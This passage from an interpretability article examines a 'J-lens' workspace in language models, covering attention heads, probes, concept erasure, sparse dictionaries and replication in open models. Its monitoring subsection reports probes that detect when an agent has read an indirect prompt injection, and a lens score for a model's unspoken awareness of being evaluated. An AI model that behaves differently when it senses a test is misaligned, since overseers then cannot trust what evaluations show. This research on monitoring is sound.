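$$\max(0,\ a + w - 1)$$

where $a$ is the strength of "animal" and $w$ the strength of "spins webs". If the researchers feed it "animal" alone with $a = 1$, its output is 0, and "animal" seems to have no effect. In the spider prompt, where $w$ is also 1, the output is 1. Other neurons could err in the opposite direction, responding strongly to an isolated vector that the rest of a real activation would suppress.

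There is also some circularity in measuring J-lens vectors this way. The J-lens defines them by their effect on the output, and part of that effect passes through the next MLP block. For a single prompt, leaving aside attention and rescaling, the vector for token $t$ at one layer is related to the vector at the next by

$$v_t^{(\ell)} = v_t^{(\ell+1)} + W_{\text{in}}^\top D\, W_{\text{out}}^\top\, v_t^{(\ell+1)}$$

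Here $W_{\text{in}}$ contains the directions the block's neurons read, $W_{\text{out}}$ contains the directions they write, and $D$ contains the slope of each neuron's response. The last term is a weighted sum of the directions the neurons read, so J-lens vectors will tend to align with what the next block reads whether or not the model has a workspace. This alignment can't fully explain the gain of 10, because the same formula applies in the first third of the layers, where the gain is about 1. But it makes a gain of 10 less impressive than it would be for vectors found in some other way.

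A high gain also doesn't show how many neurons respond, since a few very strong responses could produce it. Counting the neurons that respond is closer to what "broadcast" means. To do this, Gurnee and colleagues ranked dictionary features by alignment with the J-space, split them into six equal groups, and found the feature that best matched each neuron's input weights. If alignment made no difference, each group would contain the best match for about 17% of neurons. In the early part of the band, the most aligned group contained the best match for up to 42% of neurons, and the least aligned group for 6%.

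The directions that neurons write showed the same preference, but it peaked later in the band. The model therefore seems to read widely from the J-space soon after content appears there and to write to it most as it prepares its output. The circularity doesn't affect the result for writing, because a J-lens vector depends only on the layers above it and these neurons are in the layer below.

### Heads that relay concepts

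MLP blocks process each position separately, so only attention heads can broadcast a concept to later tokens. Gurnee and colleagues looked for heads that specialise in this by giving each head in the band two scores. Both scores use $W_{OV}$, the combined matrix that a head applies to whatever it reads.

- **Gain** is the average length of $W_{OV}v$ over all J-lens vectors $v$, divided by the same average for random directions.
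- **Label preservation** measures whether the head passes on a concept without turning it into a different one. They put the vector for "France" through the head and rank all the J-lens vectors by their similarity to the result. If "France" comes first, it scores 1, and if it comes third, it scores 1/3. They average this over the vectors and compare it with the result for random directions, so a head that copies everything equally well scores zero.

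They ranked the heads on each score and judged each one by its worse rank. A head that came 3rd for gain and 200th for label preservation would count as 200th. They called the best 1% broadcast heads.

Any such search will find some heads that score better than others, so the researchers also searched for the best heads for several other sets of directions. One set was the J-lens vectors after a random rotation, which preserves all the angles between them. The heads chosen for the real J-lens vectors scored clearly higher on both measures than those chosen for any other set, so the result must depend on the directions themselves and not only on the angles between them. Most broadcast heads were in the first half of the band.

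To find out what these heads do, Gurnee and colleagues set the heads' outputs to zero at every token. As a control, they did this to the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

| Measure | Broadcast heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 25 lens tokens that remain, at the most affected layers | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Positions where the model's top next-token prediction changes | 5% | 2% |
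| Rate at which the model reports an injected concept (normally 0.54) | 0.09 | No reduction |

They conclude from the first two rows that the heads act on the contents of the J-space and not directly on the output. The contrast is less clear once the control is taken into account. Removing broadcast heads displaced 33% of the lens tokens, compared with 14% in the control, or about 2.4 times as many. It also changed 2.5 times as many predictions, so relative to the control, the heads matter about equally for lens tokens and predictions. Two-thirds of the lens tokens survived, so most of what the J-lens shows at a position doesn't depend on these heads alone.

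The third row is more convincing. A user tells the model that someone may have implanted a thought in its activations and asks it to report anything it detects. The researchers add a J-lens vector, such as the one for "lightning", to the activations in the user's message. The model names the concept only when it reaches the point in its answer where it has to report one. To do this, it has to carry information from the user's message to a much later token, which is what broadcast heads should do. Removing these heads almost eliminated the reports, but removing random heads did not.

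When the researchers made the model claim to have detected a thought, its most likely answer was "elephant" even without an injection. The J-lens already showed "elephant" at a comma in the user's message, so the model may have retrieved its answer from there. That would be another case of the model storing information at punctuation for later use.

Broadcast heads resemble the heads that carry function vectors. Todd and colleagues gave models several examples of a task, such as turning words into their antonyms, and found that a small number of heads carry a compact vector representation of the task (*Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, 2023). Adding this vector to the activations in an unrelated prompt can make the model perform the task without any examples.

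According to Gurnee and colleagues, function vectors can also be read as vocabulary words, and the heads that carry them are at similar depths to the broadcast heads. But Todd and colleagues chose heads by their effect on a task, whereas broadcast heads are chosen because their weights indicate that they pass many concepts on unchanged. A function vector also represents an operation, such as "give the opposite", while most of the swaps above replace an operation's input, such as "France". The J-space can contain operations too, as "doubled" shows, so the same heads might carry both. Finding both sets of heads in one model and counting the overlap would show whether they do.

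### Broadcast without feedback

According to global workspace theory, ignition in the brain not only distributes information widely but also strengthens activity in the circuits that first extracted it, and feedback loops then keep it active. Dehaene and Naccache call the lack of such self-sustaining activity in transformers a key difference. A transformer only reacts to input, so it can't reproduce the patterns of spontaneous activity that distinguish a resting but conscious brain from one that is asleep or under anaesthesia. They also questioned whether transformers show ignition, and wanted evidence that content enters the workspace abruptly and in competition with other content. They accept that later experiments point to a limited capacity, but say it is still unclear whether the limits resemble those of the human workspace.

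They also suggest that two features of transformers may partly make up for the lack of feedback. Layers carry out steps one after another, as in the arithmetic prompt, so depth could play the role that time plays in the brain. When a model generates text, each new token also becomes part of its input, which creates a loop.

Gurnee and colleagues make the argument about depth more precise. A recurrent network applies the same function $f$ again and again:

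$$h_1 = f(h_0), \quad h_2 = f(h_1), \quad \dots, \quad h_L = f(h_{L-1})$$

A network with $L$ layers can do everything the recurrent network does in $L$ steps by computing $f$ in every layer. Because its layers can differ from each other, it can also do computations that the recurrent network can't do in $L$ steps. After its last layer, it can continue only by writing intermediate results as text and reading them back. Text holds far less information than an activation, so each pass loses much of what the model had represented.

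This shows that a transformer could imitate a recurrent workspace for a limited number of steps, but not that trained models do so. The gradual sharpening between about L21 and L42 in the blended-country experiment looks somewhat like a network settling on an answer over several steps, but ordinary layer-by-layer processing could look the same.

Attention also removes some of the need for feedback, because a later token can retrieve an earlier activation even if nothing has kept it active. Dehaene and Naccache describe a preliminary test of memory across a gap, which they proposed and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic designed. The first word of each sequence determines the last, with a varying number of unrelated words in between. For example, a sequence that begins with "violin" always ends with "river". Ablating the J-space impaired the model's ability to produce the last word across longer gaps,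 but not when the two words were adjacent. If the result holds up, the J-space helps connect distant parts of a text even though no activity has to persist between them.

Attention can't completely replace feedback, because a concept that first forms at layer 60 can't reach layer 30 at any position unless the model writes it out. Transformers lack the feedback that the brain has, but Biran and colleagues supplied it artificially when they corrected two-hop answers by copying activations from later layers back into earlier ones.

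## How do linear probes and sparse dictionaries differ from lenses?

Most of the evidence for broadcast so far uses J-lens vectors. Linear probes and sparse dictionaries also describe activations in terms of directions, but a probe learns one direction from labelled examples, while a dictionary learns many at once from regularities in the activations. Neither requires a concept to have a one-token name, so both can check the lens's results and find some concepts it misses.

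### Fitting a linear probe

Suppose we want to know where a model represents a word's part of speech:

1. Collect sentences and label every word as a noun, a verb and so on.
2. Run the model on them and record the activation at each word, at one layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier that predicts the labels from the activations, without changing the model.
4. Measure its accuracy on sentences that it hasn't seen.
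5. Repeat for every layer and plot accuracy against depth.

The classifier usually has the form

$$p(y \mid h) = \text{softmax}(A h + b)$$

where $A$ has one row for each label. For a yes-or-no property, a single direction $w$ is enough, and the probe answers yes when $w \cdot h + b$ is above zero.

If a linear probe's accuracy on parts of speech climbs from 60% at layer 5 to a peak of 95% at layer 12, the peak shows only that a linear classifier can recover the property most easily at layer 12. It doesn't show that the model works out parts of speech between those layers or uses them at layer 12. Layer 5 might already contain the same information in a form that no linear classifier can recover, and the last component that uses it might come before layer 12. In the invented example about Norway's currency, a probe for "Norway" could be perfectly accurate at layer 60, where changing "Norway"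 no longer affects the answer.

### Has the probe found the property or learned it?

A probe's accuracy also depends on how much the probe itself can learn. If an activation preserves everything about the input, a flexible enough classifier with enough examples can learn any task from it. To measure this effect, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the 45 part-of-speech tags used in the real task. For example, "spider" might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence. A probe can do well on this control task only by recognising individual words and memorising their tags. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

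They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model that predates most transformers:

| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger nonlinear probe scores a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe on the real task but is far better at memorising. This is one reason to prefer linear probes, although the linear probe still memorises a lot.

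The choice of measure can also change which layer looks best. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second layer gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify individual words, which helps a probe with both part-of-speech tagging and the control task. Selectivity can therefore rise with depth because individual words become harder to identify, even if the model represents parts of speech equally well at every layer.

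*Understanding AI from the Inside* treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode a property, but earlier papers gave reasons for caution. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but its control tag never changes, so a probe does best by memorising each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) built a probe whose control accuracy was 74.5%, only 19.8 points below its real accuracy. By selectivity it would rank as the worst probe in the comparison, but another of the paper's tests favoured it. The paper traces the contradiction to the assumption that activations contain no information about random labels. This assumption is false because activations contain information about which word is present, and the word determines the label.

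A control works better when it targets the shortcut a particular probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would lead to a correct answer when patched into another run. Activations from earlier in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gave every activation at a position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. In the main layers, all 50 probes beat the shuffled control, so they must detect something besides position. Their AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, was higher by an average of 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

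### Erasing a property

Even a well-controlled probe can't show that the model uses what the probe detects. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this by erasing a property from a model's activations and measuring the effect on its predictions. Their method begins with a probe for the property. Removing the probe's direction $w$ turns each activation into

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

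After researchers remove a probe's direction from the activations, the probe gives the same answer for every activation. A new probe may still detect the property along another direction, so they train one, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe does meaningfully better than always predicting the most common label. As a control, they remove the same number of random directions.

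They applied this to the last layer of BERT, which normally predicted 94% of the words in the test correctly:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Accuracy of always guessing the commonest label | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
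| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The last row gives the clearest evidence that high probe accuracy doesn't mean the model uses a property. The probe found phrase boundaries easily, but erasing them didn't hurt BERT's performance. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use the boundaries in earlier layers. Across all six properties they tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removal hurt performance, though six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. The method can also be imprecise. In the first row, erasing detailed parts of speech removed most of the 768-coordinate activation space, and even random removal lowered performance by nearly 38 points.

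They then erased properties at individual layers. When BERT had to predict a hidden word, erasing the word's broad part of speech did the most damage around layer 3 and again at layer 12, but probes could read it accurately only in the last layers. When the word was visible, probes could read its part of speech with over 80% accuracy at every layer, while erasing it did the most damage at layer 11. In both cases, probe accuracy alone would not have shown where erasure mattered most.

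Small effects from erasure are ambiguous too, because later layers can rebuild the erased information. When the word was visible, erasing its part of speech from one of the first seven layers reduced the accuracy of probes on later layers by only 6 to 13 points, compared with 17 to 46 points for erasure in the second half of the layers. The method also misses information that linear probes can't find, and it may remove other properties that correlate with the intended one.

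### Probes and lenses as monitors

Someone who only wants to detect a property may not need to know which layers use it. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) trained probes to detect when an AI agent had encountered an indirect prompt injection (instructions hidden in material it reads). Linear probes on layers 4, 12, 18 and 24 had an average AUROC of 0.964 on held-out data, ranging only from 0.948 to 0.972. Combining three neighbouring layers lowered the average slightly, and nonlinear probes did worse. A monitor could therefore use any of the four layers, but such similar scores don't show where the model recognises an attack. The probes at layers 4 and 24 could score nearly the same even if the first detects suspicious wording and the second detects a judgement about that wording.

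Trying many layers and reporting the best one makes a monitor look better than it is, unless the final test uses new data. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), which studies a model's unspoken awareness of being tested, avoids this by fixing its J-lens layers before looking at the labels. It takes the L38–92 range from Claude and maps it onto another model's layers. This mapping relies on the range being in a similar place in both models.

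A lens can serve as a monitor without labelled examples, but someone still has to choose which words to look for. Gurnee and colleagues scored evaluation awareness by taking the average log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation" in J-lens readings and subtracting the average for 100 unrelated words. They tested the score at the start of turns in Opus 4.6 transcripts, where it separated positions flagged by a natural-language autoencoder, the tool that describes activations in sentences, from other positions with an AUROC of 0.853. The score also fell on all eleven test suites when they rewrote prompts to look more like real use, and the drop was statistically significant on eight. A trained probe might do better, but it would need reliably labelled examples, which are hard to get for a state that never appears in the model's output.

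Probes and lenses can also give conflicting results about the same activations. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a JavaScript function and told it to imagine the function was written in Python. They measured how strongly the J-lens showed "python", and applied a probe for real Python code after removing the probe's J-space component. They did the same for verb tense, part of speech and capitalisation, with 24 texts for each.

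The instruction typically raised the lens measure by several standard deviations but moved the probe by no more than about one, whereas text that had the property moved the probe by three to six. In the opposite case, a past-tense sentence raised the tense probe by six standard deviations while "past" stayed far down the lens ranking. So the lens can show a concept that is active in the model but absent from the text, and a probe can detect a property whose word ranks low in the lens. The experiment exaggerates the contrast a little, because an ordinary probe would keep its J-space component and might also respond to the instruction.

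### Differences of means

The probe for Python code is a difference of means, which is the average activation for examples with the property, $\mu_1$, minus the average for examples without it, $\mu_0$. It has no weights to optimise, so it tests whether the two groups lie apart without training a classifier to separate them. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compares such a probe with a logistic classifier and a small neural network at the same layer. If the network does much better, a single direction doesn't capture all the information about the property in the activations.

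For two groups with the same Gaussian spread $\Sigma$, the best classifier uses a different direction:

$$w_{\text{means}} = \mu_1 - \mu_0, \qquad w_{\text{classifier}} = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

In an invented example, two coordinates each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 within each group. The groups differ by 1 in the first coordinate and not at all in the second, so the difference of means is (1, 0). The classifier's direction is proportional to (1, −0.9), because subtracting the second coordinate cancels noise in the first. This improves detection, but editing the activation along that direction would also change the second coordinate, which has nothing to do with the property. Differences of means are therefore a natural choice for interventions, although they include anything else that happens to differ between the two groups.

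### Splitting a concept in two

Gurnee and colleagues used differences of means to test whether the J-space matters more than the rest of a concept's representation. J-lens swaps alone can't show this, because a direction outside the J-space might work just as well. They split each concept vector into a J-space component and a remainder, then intervened with each separately.

The first experiment concerns verbal report. To get a vector for a concept, they recorded the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about" followed by the concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. The J-space component was the best approximation they could find with 16 J-lens vectors. In the middle band it held a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance. They then used the vectors in the task where the model thinks of an item from a category and names it:

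| Direction of the swap | Trials in which the new item reached the top five outputs |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors alone | 88% |
| J-space component of the concept vector | 59% |
| Remainder | 5% |

The test with injected thoughts gave a similar result. Injecting the J-space component led the model to report the concept nearly as often as injecting pure J-lens vectors did. Injecting the remainder rarely had this effect, even at several times the strength.

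The 5% might arise indirectly, if later layers detect the concept in the remainder and write it back into the J-space. To prevent this, the researchers clamped the relevant J-lens coordinates to their values from an unmodified run. The remainder's effect then fell to zero in the naming task and nearly to zero with injected thoughts.

This is strong evidence that the small component is much more effective for its size. It doesn't show that the component has more effect than the remainder when both are at their natural sizes, because the researchers rescaled all the edits to the same length. A component with 6.5% of the variance has about a quarter of the full vector's length, so they had to make it nearly four times longer relative to the remainder. Verbal report is also the test most favourable to J-lens vectors.

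The second experiment uses concepts that the model never outputs. For each intermediate concept in a set of two-hop questions, the researchers averaged activations over prompts that implied the concept through different clues and asked different things about it, then subtracted the average over all the intermediates. Varying the clues and questions makes the difference less likely to represent one particular word or answer. This time the J-space component used 25 J-lens vectors and typically accounted for 10–15% of the variance.

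| Direction of the swap | Trials in which the model gave the new concept's answer |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors alone | 60% |
| J-space component | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-space coordinates clamped | 6% |

Across 90 prompts, swapping the J-space component worked about twice as often as swapping the remainder, even though the component held far less of the variance. Clamping removed most of the remainder's effect. The size of a swap normally depends on how much of each direction the activation contains, so the rescaling problem affects this comparison less, unless the researchers matched the lengths here too.

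If the remainder changes from China to France, the clamped J-space coordinates still represent China, so the model receives conflicting information. The 6% therefore shows that the model usually follows the J-space when the two conflict. It doesn't show how well later layers could use the remainder if the J-space represented neither country. Removing the J-space coordinates instead of holding them at their old values would test that, though it might also disrupt the model's processing of the whole question.

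A probe that doesn't separate the J-space from everything outside it could mislead someone who wants to edit the model. Around 90% of what a difference of means detects lies outside the J-space. That part can be enough for accurate detection while having much less influence on the model's conclusions.

### Learning a dictionary

Probes find only what people have thought to label. A sparse autoencoder instead looks for a large set of directions from which it can rebuild any activation using only a few at a time. It first turns an activation $h$ into feature strengths $f$, then adds up the corresponding directions:

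$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = b_d + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $d_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$. Training adjusts both steps to reduce a loss such as

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises active features, so the autoencoder uses a feature only if it reduces the first term by more than it increases the second. Without the length of $d_i$ in the second term, the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making strengths tiny and directions long. Some versions drop the penalty and allow only a fixed number of features to be active at once.

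The J-space decomposition also uses sparse, non-negative sums, but it takes its directions from the J-lens. A sparse dictionary learns whichever directions best reconstruct the activations, and these may not correspond to any word. Its features have no labels, so people or a language model have to look at the texts where a feature is most active and describe what those texts have in common.

Training a sparse dictionary also takes a lot of compute. Gurnee and colleagues use a dictionary of one million features at L50 of Sonnet 4.5. A dictionary that size for one layer of Olmo 3 7B, whose activations have 4,096 coordinates, would have about 8.2 billion parameters in its encoder and decoder, more than the model itself. A J-lens matrix for the same layer has about 17 million entries. Reading the whole dictionary would also require a description of each of its million features.

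### Following features across depth

An ordinary sparse autoencoder describes one layer. If separate dictionaries at layers 20 and 40 each have a spider feature, researchers have to work out whether the two represent the same thing. A crosscoder avoids this problem by using one set of feature strengths to reconstruct several layers together:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_\ell W_e^{\ell} h_\ell + b_e\Big), \qquad \hat h_\ell = b_d^{\ell} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{\ell}$$

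$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_\ell \lVert h_\ell - \hat h_\ell\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \sum_\ell \lVert d_i^{\ell}\rVert$$

Each feature has one strength per token but a different direction at each layer. The lengths of those directions give the feature a depth profile. If $\lVert d_i^{\ell}\rVert$ is near zero up to layer 15, large from 20 to 50 and small again afterwards, the concept appears in the residual stream in the middle of the model and then fades. The direction can rotate between layers without splitting the feature in two. However, the profile is the same for every text, so it can't show that a concept appeared at layer 20 in one text and at layer 35 in another that required more steps.

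A transcoder has a different target. It reads the input to an MLP block and predicts the block's output through sparse features, so it approximates a computation as well as describing an activation. A cross-layer transcoder lets features that read from one layer contribute to the outputs of that layer's MLP block and all later ones:

$$\hat m_{\ell'} = b^{\ell'} + \sum_{\ell \le \ell'} \sum_i f_i^{\ell}\, d_i^{\ell \to \ell'}$$

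If several MLP blocks gradually strengthen "spider", one feature can account for all of their contributions. Researchers can then trace which features lead to which others. Here, a feature's depth means the layer where it reads its input, and its decoder directions show which later blocks it helps to explain. Because the transcoder is a substitute for the original MLP blocks, it could produce similar outputs by a different route. Researchers still need to intervene on the model itself to confirm the route.

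### How many features belong to the J-space?

Gurnee and colleagues used dictionary features to estimate how much of the model's representations they could name with the J-lens. They applied the lens to each feature's decoder direction as if it were an activation, then calculated the excess kurtosis of the token scores, as they did for ordinary readings. A high value means the direction points strongly towards a few J-lens vectors.

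One feature at the 99.9th percentile had a kurtosis of 20.9. Its top lens tokens were forms of "limit" in several languages. The feature also responded to phrases such as "strictly positive" and "restricted by a half-plane", where the model wasn't about to write "limit". The lens and the texts therefore gave the same interpretation, even though the dictionary learned the feature without using a vocabulary.

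A feature that makes the model write a particular word next would also have high kurtosis, so high kurtosis alone doesn't show that a feature represents an abstract concept. The researchers labelled a feature as motor if the next token was among the feature's top ten lens tokens in more than 10% of the cases where the feature was most active. The share of the dictionary made up of non-motor features above the kurtosis threshold began to rise at the start of the middle band and peaked at about 15%.

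Most features had low kurtosis, including those for the loop variable in code that counts down, the first digit of a page range in a citation, and section headings in academic papers. The top lens tokens for these features were unrelated to the texts that activated them. These features mostly represent details a model needs to process text correctly, and a lens is a poor tool for finding such details because there are no words for them.

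The 15% shouldn't be taken as the share of the model's concepts that belong to a workspace, because it counts features equally, however often the model uses them. In the second half of the band, J-space features were active less often than others, but more strongly. The threshold also depends on the vocabulary, so a feature for a concept with a long name could have low kurtosis even if the model can easily write the name. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a dictionary may also merge J-space and other content into one feature. The rise at the start of the band isn't independent evidence for the band's location, because the lens that assigns the scores works badly in the layers below.

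Still, the dictionary's features come from reconstructing activations, so the fact that MLP blocks respond strongly to the features aligned with the J-space adds some evidence for broadcast.

### Do dictionaries beat simple probes?

If labels exist, a probe usually detects a property better than any single dictionary feature. This is nearly inevitable because the probe is trained to predict the property it will be tested on and can combine every coordinate to do so. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) studied a model that predicts protein structure. A linear probe detected helices with an F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected, of 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the best single feature. For strands, another kind of structure, the scores were 0.82 and 0.51. The probes' directions were also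 more reliable for steering the model.

The dictionary still contained information about the concept, but it was spread across many features. A probe on all the features recovered about 97% of the ordinary probe's score in the main part of the model, but only 82% in the part that generates the final structure. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports a more extreme case in a model of particle-detector data. A probe predicted errors in a neutrino's estimated direction with an AUROC of 0.925, but no single feature passed the study's tests for representing these errors.

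Dictionaries do better at producing features that people can name. *SAE-Audit* (2026), which works with a language model and texts about clinical trials, compared dictionary features with individual neurons and with a dictionary of random directions. One language model described each feature, and another used the description to predict which passages would activate it. On one of the study's tasks, predicting whether trials would be completed, the results were:

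| Source of features | Descriptions that pass the standard test | Descriptions that pass a harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse dictionary | 46% | 25% |
| Neurons | 25% | 7% |
| Random dictionary | 20% | 4% |

A probe on dictionary features was 7.9 points more accurate than one on neurons, but the paper claims only that it was at least as accurate as one on random directions. A large random dictionary can evidently preserve most of the useful information. Training mainly made the features easier to interpret, and even then fewer than half of the descriptions passed.

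These results don't show that probes can replace dictionaries, because all the detection tests used properties that someone had already labelled. The protein study reports that its dictionaries also contained features for functions missing from a standard database, including a sequence pattern in a family of enzymes. A probe could have found these only if someone had already suspected they were there.

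In one direct comparison between a dictionary and the J-lens, Gurnee and colleagues gave an AI auditor either J-lens readings or dictionary features and asked it to assess 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 had represented in six transcripts. With the lens, the auditor did modestly better on four claims and worse on one. The set is small, and the correct answers came from a natural-language autoencoder that may itself be wrong. But the lens used only 25 tokens from a single layer and a fraction of the resources the dictionary needed.

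### Three ways to look for a spider

To use a J-lens on the prompt about the animal that spins webs, we run the prompt once and read the top tokens at each layer. We don't have to guess in advance that "spider" is the intermediate, and we can see at which layers it first ranks highly.

To use a probe, we must first guess which concept to look for, such as a spider. We could write prompts that imply a spider through many clues, such as eight eyes, silk or the tarantula family, and others that imply different animals. The difference between the two groups' average activations gives a direction at each layer, which we then test on the original prompt. If every spider prompt mentioned a web, the probe might detect webs instead, so the second group should include webs without spiders, such as a duck's webbed feet. We can also check where in the prompt the probe detects a spider. If it does so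 at "legs", before "spins webs", it must be responding to something else.

With a dictionary, we list the features that are active at "webs" and "is" and read their descriptions. One feature might respond to spiders in general, or several might each cover part of the concept, such as venomous spiders, cobwebs or comic-book heroes. Others might represent that a quantity is expected or that a noun phrase has just ended, which the lens is unlikely to show. A crosscoder would also give the typical range of layers for the spider feature. Even if the dictionary has no spider feature, the model may still represent the concept through a combination of other features.

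None of these readings shows that the model used "spider", but each method allows a version of the swap. With a probe, researchers would swap the spider and ant probe directions instead of the two J-lens vectors. With a dictionary, they would switch off the spider feature and activate an ant feature at the same strength.

| | J-lens | Linear probe | Sparse dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Supervision** | None for fitting; monitoring requires a choice of words | Labelled examples for every property | None for training; people or models must describe the features afterwards |
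| **What defines a direction** | Its average effect on the model's tendency to produce a token | How well it separates labelled groups, or the difference between their means | How much it helps to reconstruct activations with few features |
| **Causal grounding** | Comes from the model's average response to small changes, but a reading doesn't prove use in a given text | None from accuracy; requires removal or a swap | None from reconstruction; transcoders approximate MLP computations, but their routes need testing |
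| **Vocabulary limits** | Single tokens, unless researchers add an extension for phrases | Any property that people can label | No fixed vocabulary, but some features resist description |
| **Cost** | Many backward passes once per model, then one matrix multiplication per layer and the unembedding | Little computation for each property, plus the labelling | Large training runs and up to millions of descriptions |
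| **What it can say about depth** | Where words become readable, with poor results in early layers | Where a chosen property is easiest to read linearly | Which features one layer contains; with a crosscoder, the layers across which a feature typically persists |

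## Does the same band appear in other models?

The estimate of L38–92 comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose weights are not public, so outside researchers can't repeat the measurements on it. Even in Dehaene and Naccache's commentary, an Anthropic researcher designed the memory test. Independent evidence therefore has to come from models with public weights.

The table lists the main attempts. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, by Wang and Reid, covers Qwen3.6, Ouro and Huginn. Wang and Reid later tested Mamba, Pythia and Nemotron. The results for Qwen2.5 and Gemma deserve less weight because they are informal. They come from the article *J-Space* and from *JLence*, a code repository that rebuilds the J-lens from a description in a blog post.

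| Model | Parameters | Evidence for a band | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 27 billion | Edits used L38–75; word counts support a start, but not an end | Never names an injected concept |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 and 7 billion | Readings change with depth; swaps used preset layers | Swaps also change tasks they should leave alone |
| Gemma 2 | 2 and 9 billion | The same, with a depth profile for the larger model only | The same, in the larger model |
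| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | Readings for one prompt | No edits attempted |
| Pythia | 2.8 billion | Preset L25–75 | Two-hop swaps rarely work |
| Mamba-1, -2 and -3 | 1.5 to 2.8 billion | Preset L25–75 | Two-hop swaps rarely work |
| Nemotron-3.5 | 30 billion, 3 billion active per token | Preset L25–75 | J-lens beats the logit lens in only one of six task families |
| Ouro | 2.6 billion | A band in each of four loops | Later loops often undo a swap |
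| Huginn-0125 | 3.5 billion | No fixed band | Never names an injected concept |

### Qwen and Gemma

Qwen3.6-27B is the largest ordinary transformer in the table. The researchers edited it at layers 24 to 48 of 64 (L38–75). To see where concepts appear, they gave it the prompt "I'm thinking of the largest land animal. What do they eat?" and counted related words, such as "mammal" and "vegetation", that appeared in the readings but not in the conversation. They found no such words below layer 20 (L31), 42 words in layers 24 to 48, and 37 words from layer 55 upwards.

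This fits a band that starts near where Claude's does, although the count of zero depends on how strongly a vector must contribute to be included. The counts don't support an upper boundary, because unspoken words were more than twice as common per layer above layer 55 as in the supposed band. The upper boundary was clearer for a prompt about sport, with 123 unspoken sport words in the band and none in the last eight layers.

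These counts use prompts from the J-lens demonstration on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the inside of models. The demonstration uses a simpler method that reads the top eight tokens, and two results based on it disappeared when the researchers used sparse decomposition instead. Browsing top-token readings is therefore a poor way to locate a band.

Several of the experiments on Claude also worked on Qwen3.6-27B. Swapping one subject for another across different questions gave the expected answer in 42% of 192 trials, compared with 40% in Claude. When two countries were blended, the model also switched sharply from one to the other, with a width of 0.10, where 0.8 would mean no sharpening. But the model never named a concept that researchers had injected, and the highest-ranked one reached only rank 173.

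*JLence* found a similar change with depth in Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The J-lens's top token almost never matched the model's next-token prediction in early layers, matched it slightly more often in the middle, and much more often near the end. In layers 19 to 26 of Gemma-2-9B's 42 layers, the J-lens's top token matched 11% to 14% of the time, compared with 6% to 8% for the logit lens. This is weak evidence for a band, since any J-lens must approach the model's prediction near the output.

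Replacing "France" with "China" changed the capital, language, continent and currency together. The repository's control experiment applied the same edit to a question about Germany's capital. Qwen2.5-7B gave "Beijing" a probability of about 0.005, but Gemma-2-9B gave it 0.72. In Gemma, the edit evidently acted on something broader than France, such as European countries.

The biggest failure concerns selectivity. In Claude, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the named language but left the continuation in Spanish. In Gemma-2-9B, the same kind of swap also turned the continuation into French. Gurnee and colleagues edited only the question in Claude. If the Gemma edit also covered the Spanish passage, that alone could explain the difference.

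An ablation in Gemma-2-9B also did not show selectivity. Removing 40 J-space directions reduced multi-step reasoning by 35.6%, but removing random directions reduced it by 31.8%. However, this ablation removed the same 40 directions for every text, whereas Gurnee and colleagues removed the strongest vectors at each position.

Qwen3.6-27B gets the highest possible selectivity score, but this doesn't show that it does better than Claude. The score measures whether the language is readable only when a question needs it. In Claude, "Spanish" was about equally readable in every task, and only the effect of the swap differed.

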